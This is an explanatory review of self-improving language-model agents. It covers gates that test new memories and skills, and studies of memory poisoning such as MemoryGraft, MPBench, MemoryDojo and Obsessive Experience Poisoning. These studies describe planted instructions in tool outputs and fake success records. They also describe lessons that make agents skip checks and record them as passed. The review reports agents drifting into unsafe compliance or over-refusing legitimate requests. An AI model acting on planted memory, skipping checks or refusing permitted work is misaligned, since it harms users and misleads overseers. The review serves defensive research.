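# Learning speed and robustness to poisoned experience in self-improving agents

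## How do agents learn from experience, and where does the trade-off arise?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that produces text, carries out a task by reading files, running commands, calling other software and reacting to the results. Most such agents begin every task from the same state. A self-improving agent changes its own memory, skills, prompts, code or weights based on past tasks, so it may handle the same request differently later. Researchers usually call these agents "self-evolving". For the term to apply, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that the change come from the agent's own experience, that it persist and alter later behaviour, and that the agent have some capacity to explore or learn on its own initiative. The survey treats full autonomy as an aspiration and covers many systems that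 fall short of it.

An agent that immediately acts on every new lesson adapts quickly, but it acts on wrong lessons just as quickly. Testing each lesson first keeps out more of the wrong ones, although it also delays some good lessons and prevents the agent from ever using others.

### From one task to the next

A hypothetical coding agent maintains a small company's billing software. One night it fixes a rounding error in invoice totals and runs the test suite. An unrelated test of due dates fails, but when the agent runs the suite again, everything passes. (The test compares two dates, and the first run straddled midnight.) The agent delivers the fix, reviews its record of the task and writes a note: "The due-date test is unreliable; ignore it if it fails." It stores the note under a short description.

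The following Monday, the agent is asked to add late fees, and the due-date test fails again. A similarity search finds the note, and the software around the model pastes it into the prompt. The agent then ignores the failure, although this time the new code does miscalculate due dates.

Experience means either the record of a past task or a lesson drawn from it that the agent can reuse. In the story, the agent went wrong when it turned the record into a lesson. From the same record it could have written "This test can fail around midnight; run it again, and take a second failure seriously", which would have been useful for years. Monday's outcome fits both notes equally well, because the passing tests were evidence about the rounding fix, which was correct, and not about either note. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) base much of their argument in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of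 108 methods, on this gap between record and lesson. They point out that a valid patch can yield an overgeneralised memory, while a failed attempt can contain a correct diagnosis.

The billing agent kept its lesson in text memory, but an agent can also keep a lesson in a skill, its harness, or its weights. A skill is stored instructions or code that the agent reuses, such as a script that runs the tests with the clock frozen at noon. The harness is everything around a fixed language model (prompts, code, tools), and an agent that can edit its harness could change the test runner to retry every failure. The weights are the model's numerical parameters. In SEAL (2025), which *ENGRAM* (2026) lists among the weight-changing systems, a model writes its own training material and then trains on it.

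A change to the harness or the weights usually affects more decisions than a note does, and it is harder to trace or undo. Zhou and colleagues catalogue 108 methods, of which 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the harness or the organisation of the work, and 14 change weights. The experiments on checking described below also mostly concern text memory, skills and harnesses.

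### Promotion, gates and their two errors

The billing agent's note took effect as soon as it entered the store. Promotion is the step at which a stored lesson, skill or change begins to influence the agent's behaviour, and it can happen long after storage. A gate is a rule that decides whether to promote a proposed change. The glossary of *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review that covers robots, adds that the gate's decision should rest on "protected evidence".

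A gate commonly compares the current agent, called the incumbent, with a candidate, which is the same agent with the proposed change. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the next incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. To compare them, the designer runs both on held-out tasks, which are separate from the tasks the agent learned from. For the billing agent, these might be twenty old bugs with known fixes. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, divided 89 command-line tasks into 50 for learning, 14 for the gate and 25 for the final score. The final score needs separate tasks because the gate selects agents that did well on its own tasks, so scores on those tasks overstate the selected agent's ability.

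A false acceptance is promoting a change that does not improve the agent, and a harmful acceptance is promoting one that makes it worse. A false rejection is refusing a change that would have improved it. Testing on the twenty old bugs can easily produce both false acceptances and false rejections. If none of the bugs involves due dates, neither the bad note nor the careful note about midnight changes the score, so no threshold can separate them. A gate that rejects only changes that lower the score accepts both notes, and a gate that requires a higher score rejects both.

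Real gates make this kind of mistake. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the gate tested three memory patches on a small set of tasks and measured drops of 10.4 and 6.2 points for two of them. On a separate frozen set, all three resulting memories scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above the original memory. The frozen set showed none of the harm that would have justified rejecting the patches, though it doesn't show that each patch was an improvement on its own.

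*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) puts the balance between the two errors into one line. Let a proposal be beneficial with probability $\pi$, with average gain $G$ if it is beneficial and average loss $L$ if it is not. Let the gate accept beneficial proposals with probability $\alpha$ and harmful ones with probability $\beta$. The expected change to the agent is positive exactly when

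$$\pi \alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L.$$

The choice of gate depends on the size of the harm. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 30 are beneficial and 70 harmful, and each beneficial change counts as one unit of gain.

| Gate | Beneficial changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Net, if a harmful change costs 1 unit | Net, if it costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
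| None | 30 | 70 | −40 | −320 |
| Lenient ($\alpha$ = 0.8, $\beta$ = 0.1) | 24 | 7 | +17 | −11 |
| Strict ($\alpha$ = 0.4, $\beta$ = 0.01) | 12 | 0.7 | +11.3 | +8.5 |

The lenient gate wins when mistakes are cheap. When they are expensive it leaves the agent worse off than if it had learned nothing, and the strict gate, which throws away more than half of the good ideas, comes out ahead. (The sums treat changes as independent and additive, which real lessons often aren't.)

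The table also shows how comparing published error rates can mislead. The lenient gate accepts 10% of harmful proposals, yet harmful changes make up 7 of the 31 it accepts, or about 23%. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the second kind of figure, defining its "false accept" rate as the fraction of accepted replacements that are actually worse. Both measures are reasonable, but the second depends heavily on how good the proposals were, so the same gate's rate can vary widely between proposers.

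In the general case, no gate can avoid the trade-off entirely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats agents as programs and proves that, when proposals may refer to themselves and the programs' behaviour is unbounded, no gate that always finishes can guarantee both that it accepts only improvements and that it accepts every improvement. Either guarantee alone is trivial, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. With bounded evaluation and a finite number of proposals, exhaustive checking provides both guarantees, but only for the bounded score that the gate measures. For the billing agent, that score is performance on twenty old bugs, so the guarantees don't extend to next year's bugs, which are the ones its owner cares about.

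### What makes a check objective

A check is objective when its result comes from running the task or from a fixed scorer, rather than from the agent's opinion of its own work. For example, running the billing agent with and without the note and counting repaired bugs is an objective check. Asking the agent, or a second copy of the same model, whether the note looks helpful is not. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, reports that execution catches runtime failures, while a language model acting as judge can assess a wider range of qualities. However, the judge's standards may drift, and a skill can satisfy the wording of the judge's criteria without being any good.

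An objective result can still be about the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues find that 99 of their 108 methods use execution outcomes somewhere in building or choosing updates, but those outcomes may not test the update itself. The billing agent's tests passed, but they measured the patch rather than the note. An objective check of the note would have had to measure what the agent does later with the note in its prompt.

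### Voyager's rule and current practice

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential system built to explore the game Minecraft, shows the distinction well. It used GPT-4 to write small programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel, ran each program, and fed game messages and error reports back to the model so it could revise. A second instance of GPT-4 then judged, given the task and the state of the game, whether the program had succeeded. Programs judged successful went straight into a skill library, from which Voyager retrieved the five most relevant skills for each new task. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moved on to another task.

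So Voyager did have a gate, which tested each skill on that skill's own task. As Shang and colleagues point out, it never tested whether the skill made the agent worse at anything else. This probably did little harm in Minecraft, since a shovel program has little bearing on fighting zombies, although Voyager did build complex skills out of simpler ones. The agent found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the comparison systems.

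The verdict also came from a model, though that model was given the game state. It sometimes erred, for example by failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. An error like that can keep a working program out of the library. When the designers removed the verification step, the number of items found fell by 73%. That drop combines the effect of gating with other effects, because the step also provided feedback on what to fix and signalled when to move on.

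Systems since then have varied in how carefully they guard against bad changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes a range of systems that apply some safeguard before reusing a revised skill, such as executing it, checking that results agree, replaying old tasks, or making the change reversible. But according to *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the usual test for edits to a skill document still accepts any edit that raises an overall validation score, however slightly. *PACE* (2026) criticizes self-evolving agents for putting almost all their effort into proposing changes and almost none into deciding whether to keep them.

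The research loop in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) resembles the billing agent's. In each round, the agent uses skills from a library to start a new solution or to refine or debug the current one. An evaluator runs the resulting code, scores the solution and returns feedback, and a skill writer records lessons. The agent, not the evaluator, decides whether to create a skill.

### Three meanings of "slower learning"

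People say that gates slow learning down, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean delay. Zhou and colleagues separate four moments: the agent observes something, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. A gate lengthens the gap between proposal and adoption, which does harm only if the agent would have used the lesson in the meantime. The billing agent wrote its note on a Monday and needed it the following Monday, so a three-day gate would not have slowed it down. The same gate would slow down an agent whose tasks repeat every few minutes. It would also slow down Live-SWE-agent, a coding system in the same survey, which builds tools for itself halfway through a repair and needs them before that repair is over.

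They may instead mean good changes that the gate never accepts. These are lost unless the agent proposes them again. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on streams of simulated trading tasks and found a loss of roughly this kind. The agents could produce candidate updates with substantial gains on held-out tasks, but the updates they selected consistently achieved smaller gains. Some of this shortfall may come from promoting the wrong candidate rather than rejecting the right one, but in both cases the agent had already found a better change and did not keep it.

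The third meaning is computation. To test one note on twenty old bugs, with and without the note and three times each to average out luck, the billing agent needs 120 runs. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) counts this cost as the average number of verifier calls per candidate update, which lets researchers compare gates by experiment. Whether 120 runs is a lot depends on reuse. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost of producing and selecting a change, $C_{\text{evolve}}$, over the $N$ times the agent uses it, and add the cost $C_{\text{use}}$ of running the agent once:

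$$\overline{C}_N = \frac{C_{\text{evolve}}}{N} + C_{\text{use}}.$$

Testing the note adds the equivalent of 30 runs per use if the note is used four times, but only a tenth of a run per use if it is used 1,200 times.

A designer can often reduce computation, delay, or the number of good changes rejected by letting one of the others increase. Repeating each test more times uses more computation, but fewer good changes are rejected by bad luck. Testing changes in weekly batches saves computation but adds delay. A claim that some gate "slows learning by a fifth" is therefore hard to use until one knows which of the three increased and what happened to the other two.

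### Accident and attack

Contamination is harm from defective lessons in an agent's store, whatever their origin. It can arise entirely by accident, as when the billing agent misread a coincidence. In work by Shang and colleagues, some skills that an agent had distilled from its own completed tasks lowered its success on other tasks.

In a variant of this example, someone outside the company posts a comment in the project's issue tracker claiming that the maintainers have retired the due-date test and that failures no longer matter. The agent reads the comment while working and writes the same note. This is poisoned experience, which someone has planted or shaped so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Researchers usually measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted content changes the agent's behaviour as the attacker wanted.

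An accidental error and a planted lesson can put the same words in an agent's memory and cause the same damage. Accidental errors don't depend on how the gate that screens new lessons works, so a designer can estimate how many get through by testing the gate on a sample of them. An attacker who knows or guesses how the gate works can write a lesson that performs well on every likely held-out task and goes wrong only in the situation the attacker cares about. A low false-acceptance rate on accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that the gate will stop planted lessons. Once accepted, a planted lesson can remain in memory long after the task that introduced it.

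## How does bad experience get into an agent, and why does it last?

A planted lesson can steer an agent in a later task only if the agent writes something to memory, the entry carries the attacker's message, and the agent retrieves that entry during the later task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies an outside attacker who can place text in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs that the agent will read, but can't edit the agent's memory, change its instructions or pose as its user. Ordinary prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document hijacks the current task, works only while that text is in the model's context, whereas one successful write to memory can affect later tasks.

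### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content. In the simplest, an explicit instruction does both. If the billing agent's owner tells it to remember that the company invoices in euros, the agent stores exactly that. But a language model receives its owner's messages and the text of an issue tracker as one stream of words, with no firm boundary between instructions and data, so a sentence in the tracker that reads like a request to remember something can have the same effect.

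A second channel is the system prompt, where developers give the agent standing instructions, often including one to save anything relevant or important. The model checks each piece of incoming text against that policy, but the policy is vague and the model cannot reliably identify a statement's source. A false claim about the due-date test can therefore be saved as easily as a true one, even if it contains no instruction.

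The third channel is compaction, in which the agent summarises the conversation history and stores the summary. This happens when the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, or when a session ends. The prompts for this step typically contain no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An outsider can also influence when compaction happens by supplying long documents, which use up the available space.

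Finally, an agent may turn the record of a finished task into a skill. Any bad step in that record then becomes part of the skill. Poisoning a skill does more damage than poisoning a stored fact, because the agent executes the skill, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

Those descriptions contain five of the nine weaknesses that Dash and colleagues identify. Three more are omissions in how developers build agents: text from all sources shares one context, nothing checks an entry after the agent decides to store it and before it is stored, and nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. The ninth affects agents that refine their own skills. Such an agent treats each run that finishes without an error as evidence for every step in the skill, including a planted one, and builds later revisions around that step.

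Most of this amounts to saying that these agents have no gate. What they write, they promote.

Dash and colleagues also cite real incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, reported by a security blog and by researchers at Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. They don't describe what damage followed, if any. The rates below all come from experiments.

### Are eager agents easier to poison?

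Dash and colleagues built MPBench to test whether agents that write to memory freely and read from it often are easier to poison. The benchmark has 3,240 test cases in seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running scripts. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to a planted instruction. A separate language model then checks the agent's memory for that instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent receives a related request, and the experimenters check whether its response reflects the instruction.

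They ran two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model (GPT-OSS-120B) with default settings. Their "attack success rate" counts entries that reached memory, whether or not they changed behaviour, so the table labels those figures "stored". The "then used" columns give the share of stored entries that influenced the later session.

| Form of the planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: then used |
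|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Record of a success that never happened | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task record that becomes a skill | no such channel | – | 58% | 62% |

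Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of attempts that succeeded end to end. Across the five forms that both agents were exposed to, this share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to three design choices. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and copies stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to call a search tool.

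The gap is large, but the two products differ in all three respects at once, so the experiment can't show how much each choice matters. Dash and colleagues say that free writing and retrieval help on long tasks, which may well be true, but MPBench measures only the harm, and no one measured how much HERMES benefits. The delivery was also somewhat artificial. For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark gave the agent the planted text directly, labeled as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it through a tool.

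Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They kept the agent's tasks and model fixed and swapped the memory system. In each of 93 runs, a single planted instruction appeared in a tool's output during the first task, and the agent then worked through a series of ordinary tasks in the same field. These are their results with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Runs in which some of the planted content reached memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it |
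|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Four of the five systems stored the planted content almost every time, so storage can't explain the differences among those four. Retrieval explains much more. For instance, Graphiti keeps full records of past sessions but returns only short extracted facts when searched. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out.

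Their data also provide a little evidence about the benefit. In a separate test, they first filled each memory with about 50 earlier conversations, ran the poisoned tasks, and then asked a question about the old conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered correctly 77% and 75% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the others. The same two systems were also the most exposed, with the agent acting on the planted instruction in about 5% of later tasks, compared with at most 2.6% for the others. This is the trade-off one would expect, since a search that finds more useful material also finds more harmful material. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only five systems and the other three don't fit this pattern. Letta recalled slightly more than Mem0, yet its agent never acted on the planted instruction.

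The ranking also depends on how the attack is tuned. When Yang and colleagues used an automated search to tune the planted text to each memory system, the agent acted on it in 9% to 46% of later tasks, and Letta moved from the middle of the ranking to the top. Results against untuned attacks may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a memory system.

### Records of successes that never happened

Agents often choose which past experience to reuse by how closely it resembles the new task, although resemblance doesn't indicate whether the record is true. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploited this by planting false records of past successes, phrased like common requests, through a document that looked like ordinary project documentation.

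The agent was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. It may run code that it finds in documentation, and it built a store of 110 records by running code from the document. Of these, 100 described sound practice, and the other 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and recording it as passed. Each of those 10 was labeled as validated and safe.

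Srivastava and He then put 12 routine requests to the agent. It retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 (48%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store. A random draw would have produced about four. The retrieval method helped the attack because the agent searched once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning, then pooled the top three results from each, so a planted record needed to rank in the top three of only one search.

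Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to imitate the unsafe patterns, but they don't report how often. They also wrote the 12 requests themselves, and several deal with the same subjects as the planted records, such as checking data formats and anonymising data. An agent handling real requests might well retrieve fewer of the planted records.

Other researchers have since measured the missing step and found that agents sometimes imitate planted records, but far from always. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted MemoryGraft to an agent that answers school mathematics questions, and the planted records changed its behaviour in 53% of cases. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same attack to two agents that turn experience into skills, and measured success rates between 12% and 55%, depending on the agent and the task.

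### Lessons that are true where they were learned

Comparing a false record with what happened can, at least in principle, expose it. That check doesn't catch a lesson that was correct in its original setting but is wrong elsewhere. Suppose the billing agent spends a week on one customer whose contract counts due dates in working days. The agent learns to count due dates that way, and every test that week confirms the lesson. If it then applies the lesson to all customers, it will miscalculate everyone else's invoices.

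Wang and colleagues call their version of this Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual cases in conversation. For each case, the attacker recommends a method that suits it but fails on most others, and describes a disaster that would follow from not using that method. The agent then writes the harmful rule itself, without the attacker ever stating it, when it reflects on the cases and draws a general lesson.

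In one example, the agent concluded that it must check the weather before making any travel arrangement. This rule is sensible for a beach holiday in hurricane season, but the agent also checked the forecast first when it was later asked to book a flight to an indoor business meeting. One wasted query is trivial, but an agent that adds needless steps to every booking becomes slow and expensive.

Accuracy fell much more in other fields. On 350 school mathematics questions, a simple GPT-4o agent scored 83% without memory and 91% when it could learn from experience, then fell to 40% after poisoning. On medical exam questions, the scores were 84%, 87% and 43%. In both fields, the poisoned agent did far worse than one with no memory. In tool use, accuracy fell only from 98% to 87%, but the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.9.

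A further test by Wang and colleagues suggests that true lessons are less dangerous than false ones. When they removed the disasters and left only the cases with their correct solutions, the attack succeeded 10% to 18% of the time, compared with 52% to 72% for the full version. Most of the harm came from the disasters attached to the lessons. The attack was strongest when all the cases that the agent reflected on together were adversarial, and it had little effect when only a few were.

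The mixing test by Wang and colleagues suggests that some delay can improve a lesson even without a formal gate. An agent that waits and draws its lessons from a varied batch of tasks sees ordinary cases that count against an odd rule, which it would not have if it wrote a lesson after every task. This is an inference, because the test didn't compare the two schedules directly.

Stronger models offered no clear protection. The attack succeeded about 30% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and more than half the time against the larger GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 running inside OpenClaw, accuracy dropped from 99% to 29% on the mathematics questions, but only from 93% to 69% on the medical questions.

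How far this applies to agents that learn skills is disputed. Zhang and colleagues tried Obsessive Experience Poisoning on their two skill-learning agents, and it succeeded only 0% to 21% of the time. But they were presenting a rival attack, so they had little incentive to make this one work well, and they had to adapt it to a setting it wasn't designed for. They also tried two earlier attacks on skill learning. In 24 of 36 attempts, the agent's process for forming skills rejected the material. The complete target behaviour ended up in a skill only three times, so crude attacks, at least, often fail on these agents.

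Their own attack uses only experiences in which the agent succeeded and passed an objective check of the task. The agent can still learn a harmful skill from these successes, much as the billing agent wrote a bad note based on a correct fix. The attack worked between 18% and 96% of the time across six combinations of agent and task, but it assumes more access, because the attacker selects which successes the agent learns from.

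### Harm without an attacker

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined what happens when agents improve themselves without outside interference. They call self-improvement that deviates in unintended and sometimes harmful ways "misevolution", and looked for it in the agents' models, memory, tools and workflows. They found that it was widespread, even in agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, then a leading model. In some cases, the agent's safety behaviour weakened as it accumulated memories. In others, the agent created and later reused tools that introduced security vulnerabilities.

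An agent can become less safe even if every task it learns from is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from benign tasks, on the web and in simulated physical environments, and then put them in high-risk situations. The agents behaved less safely than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that records of completed work strengthen an agent's tendency to act when it should refuse, because those records are all about carrying things out.

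The billing agent might hold a hundred accurate records of jobs it finished promptly, all of them examples of doing what was asked. If it then receives an email asking it to change the bank account printed on every invoice, those records could lead it to comply.

No entry in such a store is false, and probably none is harmful alone. A gate that examined entries one at a time would have little reason to reject any. If its held-out tasks were ordinary billing jobs, the agent's scores might even improve as it became more willing to proceed. To detect the drift, the designer would have to include held-out requests that the agent should decline.

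Zhao and colleagues tested a more realistic mixture, in which agents met both benign and harmful tasks and kept experience of refusing. Keeping this experience reduced the loss of safety, but the agents then began to refuse legitimate requests. An owner therefore has to check both for harmful tasks the agent carries out and for legitimate ones it refuses. A score that counts only completed tasks or only blocked harms will miss one of these errors.

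### Lessons that the agent ignores

All of this assumes that stored experience changes what the agent does, which depends heavily on the form of the experience. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by damaging the experience and checking whether results changed, across four self-improving frameworks, 13 models and nine test environments. The paper separated raw experience (step-by-step records of past tasks) from condensed experience (the summaries and rules that an agent distils from those records).

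Agents depended strongly on the raw records. Emptying them, or swapping in records from unrelated tasks, lowered performance on most tests. Similar changes to the condensed lessons usually made almost no difference, even when the experimenters replaced all the text with meaningless symbols.

The same researchers also tested ReasoningBank, a framework that stores only condensed lessons, to see whether raw records had drowned out the lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had a negligible effect, and occasionally improved the result slightly. Having a block of text in the prompt evidently helped, largely regardless of its content. Larger models did better overall and were no more sensitive to the lessons.

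Zhao and colleagues trace this to three causes. Many condensed lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models give more weight to the immediate situation than to retrieved text, and on some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. The exceptions included some tests of expert knowledge, where raw and condensed experience mattered about equally.

The trade-off between speed and safety nearly disappears for lessons the agent would ignore. A gate that delays or wrongly rejects such a lesson has no effect on learning, though testing the lesson still takes computation. If the lesson is bad, it does no damage even without a gate.

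An agent that disregards symbols, or advice about an unrelated task, may still follow a false lesson that is specific and seems to apply, so this is not a reliable defence. In the experiments on Obsessive Experience Poisoning, the agent condensed its cases into a rule and then applied it 59% of the time in mathematics and 52% in medicine. When the agent saw the same cases without summarising them, the attack's success rate fell to 47% and 34%. Similarly, in MemoryDojo, Letta's agent acted on about 24% of the occasions when it retrieved the planted content with the untuned instruction, and 64% with the tuned one. Accidents may often produce vague lessons, which are easy to ignore, but an attacker can take care to write specific ones.

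### Why bad entries stay

A bad entry needs no further action to stay in the store. In tool-use tests by Wang and colleagues, their attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 more ordinary queries.

Bad entries also multiply. When an agent retrieves a planted instruction and acts on it, it stores a record of the new task that also contains the instruction. Yang and colleagues traced this in all five memory systems. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where an agent retrieved planted content, it retrieved at least one entry that it had written or rewritten after the original exposure. Deleting only the original entry would leave those behind. Errors can similarly pass from one skill to the next in agents that build new skills out of old ones.

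The influence of bad experience can also fade. In runs of up to 60 tasks, the planted instruction had less effect over time in four of the five systems, as newer entries competed with it for retrieval. The exception was Letta, which keeps a core section of memory permanently in the agent's context. Its agent kept acting on the instruction in about 15% of tasks, however long ago the instruction had appeared. When memory already held 50 old conversations, the instruction had more competition and every system was less affected. However, a good lesson that the agent rarely needs would presumably fade in the same way.

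Some bad lessons eventually cause a visible failure, and the agent learns from it. But many of the lessons in these experiments tell the agent to skip a check or mark it as passed, which hides the failures that would show the lesson is wrong. The billing agent's note works this way, because the agent records each job with an ignored failure as another success. By the time a customer complains about the late fees, the agent may have a dozen records of successful jobs with the note in its prompt.

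## Does checking every new skill slow an agent down?

Shang and colleagues at Tencent let one agent use every skill it wrote and had an otherwise identical agent test each skill before using it. Over five rounds of learning, the agent that tested its skills fell behind only once, by a single task, and it finished far ahead. But the tests probably took seven to fourteen times as many agent runs as the learning itself.

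### Cold, Warm and Hot skills

Both agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks in which a program checks each result. In every round, each agent attempted the 50 learning tasks three times and then wrote skills from its records. Each skill was a short text with a name, a condition for using it and some advice. The gate used 14 separate tasks, and Shang and colleagues kept the remaining 25 for a final test.

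The gate is called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. A new skill starts out Cold, meaning the system stores it but the agent can't see it. To become Warm, the skill has to pass three checks. First, a simple program confirms that the required fields are present and well formed. The agent then attempts the gate tasks with and without the skill, and the skill passes this replay if it doesn't lower the success rate. Finally, a language model checks the skill for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

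The agent still can't see a Warm skill, because individually harmless skills can cause harm when combined. For example, one of the billing agent's skills might tell it to stop at the first failing test, and another might tell it to rerun any failing test five times. An agent with both would have contradictory instructions.

So the gate also tests skills in combination. It finds the Warm skill that would most improve the success rate on the gate tasks, and promotes it to Hot only if the measured rate rises. It keeps adding skills to the Hot set this way until no remaining skill helps. Only Hot skills enter the agent's prompt.

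### Five rounds with and without the gate

An agent with three handwritten skills and no learning solved 46% of the learning tasks. These are the scores of the two learning agents on the same tasks:

| Round | No gate: tasks solved | No gate: skills in prompt | Gate: tasks solved | Gate: skills in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
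| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated agent lost most of its gains after round 3, while the gated agent improved in every round with about a fifth as many skills. The final difference was largest on the 17 hardest tasks, where the ungated agent solved 6 and the gated agent solved 10.

The breakdown by difficulty doesn't quite match these totals. For the ungated agent, it adds up to 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the reported scores. If the breakdown is right, the gated agent was 4 points behind in round 2 and 2 points ahead in round 3. Either way, checking set the agent back by one or two tasks out of 50 early on.

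Shang and colleagues then removed parts of the gate one at a time and looked at the result after five rounds:

| Version of the gate | Tasks solved | Skills in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| Without the format check | 70% | 37 |
| Without the language model's review | 68% | 40 |
| Without the test in combination | 64% | 58 |
| Without the single-skill replay | 62% | 45 |

The two checks that run the agent appear to matter most, although the format check's contribution is a single task. Shang and colleagues conclude that the three single-skill checks catch largely different bad skills. That may be true, but total scores can't show it. One would have to compare which skills each check rejected.

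### How one skill passes its errors to another

Shang and colleagues attribute the ungated agent's decline partly to mistakes in old skills, which can carry over into new ones because the agent has its existing skills in the prompt when it writes more. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a version-control program, led to two more skills for related operations in the next round. Both remained after the experimenters deleted the original.

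The researchers removed eight skills they had identified as harmful from the ungated agent after round 5, when its score had fallen 12.3 points from its peak. The score recovered by 1.7 points. Removing the descendants of those skills as well brought the total recovery to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 points lost. A real system could not easily remove the descendants, because skill libraries don't usually record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one.

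These figures are consistent with inheritance but are weak evidence for it. With three attempts at each of 50 tasks, 1.7 points is only two or three runs out of 150. After the experimenters deleted the original git skill, the agent failed four of the seven git tasks in the final test set (57%), but the agent with only handwritten skills failed 68% of all the test tasks.

Shang and colleagues also call the damage irreversible, which overstates the result. The model's weights never changed and the skills are text, so loading a saved copy of the 105 skills from round 3 would restore the agent to its state in that round. The owner would lose any good skills the agent had written since.

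### How much do the curves prove?

The five-round scores come from the tasks the agents learned from, so they partly measure how well each agent remembered them. On the 25 test tasks, the gated agent's final skills raised its score from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. The same skills also helped four other models, by two to four tasks each. But Shang and colleagues don't report the ungated agent's score on these tasks, so it's unclear whether the gate's 22-point lead holds on unseen Terminal-Bench problems.

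Shang and colleagues also compared the gated and ungated agents on 200 tasks from another benchmark, which asks for single shell commands. The agent with handwritten skills, which did no learning, scored 57.5%, the ungated agent 65.5% and the gated agent 69%. The gate added only 3.5 points, and the ungated agent beat the handwritten skills by 8 points despite its supposedly contaminated skills. The researchers suggest that bad skills do less damage on short tasks, which seems plausible.

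Chance may also explain some of the results, because the 95% confidence intervals around the five-round scores are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues argue that chance could not produce two such differently shaped curves, but they report only one sequence of rounds for each agent. The final gap of 11 tasks is hard to dismiss, but the ungated agent's fall of only six tasks from its peak could well be luck.

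The gate's measurements are noisier still. Each of its 14 tasks is worth 7 points, and even with three attempts per task, one lucky run moves the score by 2.4 points. A skill that made no difference could therefore fail the single-skill replay nearly half the time.

Luck must also have helped some skills pass the gate. A skill becomes Hot only if it raises the measured score, which takes at least one extra success in 42 runs. Even if three of the final 37 skills were the handwritten ones, the other 34 needed measured gains totalling at least 81 percentage points. An agent that already solves a third or more of its tasks has at most 67 points left to gain. The gate may still have selected better skills on average, but it can't have confirmed that each one helped.

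Finally, nobody attacked either agent, so the experiment concerns only accidental errors.

### What the replays cost

Shang and colleagues say that the gate adds little overhead and that the format check and the replay need no calls to a language model. But the replay runs the agent, which calls a language model for every command, so they can only mean that no separate model judges the outcome.

The paper doesn't report how many runs the gate used, but we can estimate it. The ungated agent wrote 33 to 38 new skills per round, so we assume the gated agent wrote 35 and that all of them reached the replay. Shang and colleagues averaged three replays when testing combinations and needed at most 14 combinations per round. They don't clearly state how many replays they used for single skills, so we estimate the total for both one and three.

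| Step | Extra agent runs per round |
|---|---|
| Current skills alone, for comparison | 14 to 42 |
| Each of 35 new skills on 14 tasks | 490 to 1,470 |
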